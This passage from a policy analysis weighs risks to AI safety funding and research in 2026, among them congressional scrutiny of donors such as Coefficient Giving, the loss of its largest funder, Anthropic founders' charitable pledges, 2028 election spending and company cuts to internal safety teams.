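- In May the House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for documents as part of an investigation into conflicts of interest at nonprofits. It was interested in Sam Altman's personal investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*.
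- The writer Kevin Bass called for Congress to investigate how METR gets its money, as Protos reported.
- A conservative group attacked Coefficient Giving for past donations to groups that wanted to defund the police, according to Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups*. Coefficient says it stopped making such grants in 2021.

Those old donations may put Coefficient at greater risk of an inquiry than its AI grants do, because Trump's 2025 memorandum lists "extremism on migration, race, and gender" among its warning signs of political violence. An inquiry that only made donors disclose their stakes in AI companies might help, but threatening their tax status would punish them for far more than secrecy.

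### Case two: losing the largest private funder

Manifund estimates that AI safety will receive $1.85 billion in 2026, about $1 billion of it from Coefficient. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped all of Coefficient's share, along with the $34 million that Moskovitz gave or pledged through two other funds, about $820 million would remain. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation's uncertain $250 million as well would leave about $570 million, roughly what the whole field received in 2025.

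By that measure the field would go back about a year, a serious loss but not a collapse. Some organisations would suffer much more than others. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Groups with several years of money in hand could look for new donors, while those due for renewal might have to lay people off. The remaining funders would also need experienced staff, who are already scarce, to judge a large number of applications.

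The couple are unlikely to run out of money. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, their foundation, Good Ventures, has about $10 billion, on top of Moskovitz's personal fortune of about $11 billion. If they lost interest in AI, the foundation's money would have to go to other charitable causes.

Anthropic's founders could replace them. The company listed its shares on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites an estimate from earlier in 2026 that each founder held roughly 1.8 percent of the company. If they still do, the pledges are worth about $150 billion on paper, and giving 1 percent of that to safety each year would more than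 replace Coefficient. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient.)

But the founders haven't promised any particular share to AI safety, and groups that review Anthropic would depend on the wealth of the people who run it. The money could also shrink. A commenter on Chen's questions for grantmakers cited Claude's estimate of a 10 percent chance that the leading AI companies lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and would have guessed higher. Even after such a fall in value, the pledges would be worth about $30 billion, though the founders might give more slowly.

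The damage would also depend on why Moskovitz left. Other donors could fill much of the gap if he preferred another cause, but they might hold back too if a tax investigation drove him out.

### The 2028 elections

Opponents will almost certainly spend heavily in 2028, when voters choose a new president as well as a new Congress. They did poorly in the 2026 races that got the most attention, and 66 percent of registered voters in an October survey wanted more AI regulation. Electing an ally as president would still help them considerably, because that ally would gain the president's powers over agencies, purchasing and lawsuits in January 2029.

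The spending may do more to silence candidates than to change votes. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that conspicuous industry money has already led some candidates to avoid commenting on AI. He also warns safety donors that a sudden flood of money from newly rich AI employees could provoke a backlash if it went through only a few organisations. He recommends funding a wider range of groups across both parties, which would also make it harder to dismiss safety rules as one faction's project.

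### Companies' own safety teams

An AI company can cut its safety team without approval from Congress or a court. OpenAI disbanded two such teams in 2024. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats pressed the company over safety researchers it had fired and asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Most executives who make such cuts do not oppose AI safety but may want the money or computing power for a product, so further cuts are likely whatever the federal government does.

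These cuts affect research more directly than anything else in the table. Only people inside a company can routinely study how it trains its most advanced models, so a university that hired the same researchers couldn't give them that access. The White House accord commits six companies to forming internal safety teams by December 31, but a company could keep that promise with a small team that has little say over releases. California's law would help only if a cut made a company break its own published safety plan.

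### Criticism that could improve the work

Scientific criticism is the opponents' most useful method, because researchers can act on it. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing defenders of technological progress doubt that AI agents act of their own volition. The Hugging Face attack still concerns them, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. They want researchers to spell out how a catastrophe would happen and to examine the assumptions behind each estimate of its probability.

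Safety funders could adopt that advice immediately. They could ask applicants which route to disaster their project would help prevent and what result would show that it had failed. Some exploratory projects would not fit these requirements, so funders shouldn't impose them on everyone. Criticism could also do harm if it persuaded funders to abandon a sound line of research, though they could resume it if later evidence supported it.

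Political abuse offers no such guidance. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement was "on an up", citing attendance at its October conference in New York. He has an interest in saying so, but there is little sign that ridicule has driven people away.

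### What would change the ratings

Some of the ratings could change within weeks. If a defence or spending bill in December contained a bare freeze on state laws, a federal ceiling would no longer be unlikely. The standards promised under the White House's plan for company auditors are due by January 31, 2027. If the companies missed their deadlines and the administration did nothing, its powers would seem less likely to help.

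The first appeals court ruling on a state frontier safety law would raise or lower the rating for lawsuits. The important evidence on antitrust would be a case where a company dropped a joint safety project on legal advice.

A subpoena or audit notice to Good Ventures would immediately make a tax attack more likely. The likely damage would fall if Anthropic's founders began making large, publicly disclosed grants to groups independent of the company. To assess company teams, outsiders would need figures that developers rarely publish: how many people work on safety, how much computing power they get, and how often they have delayed a release.
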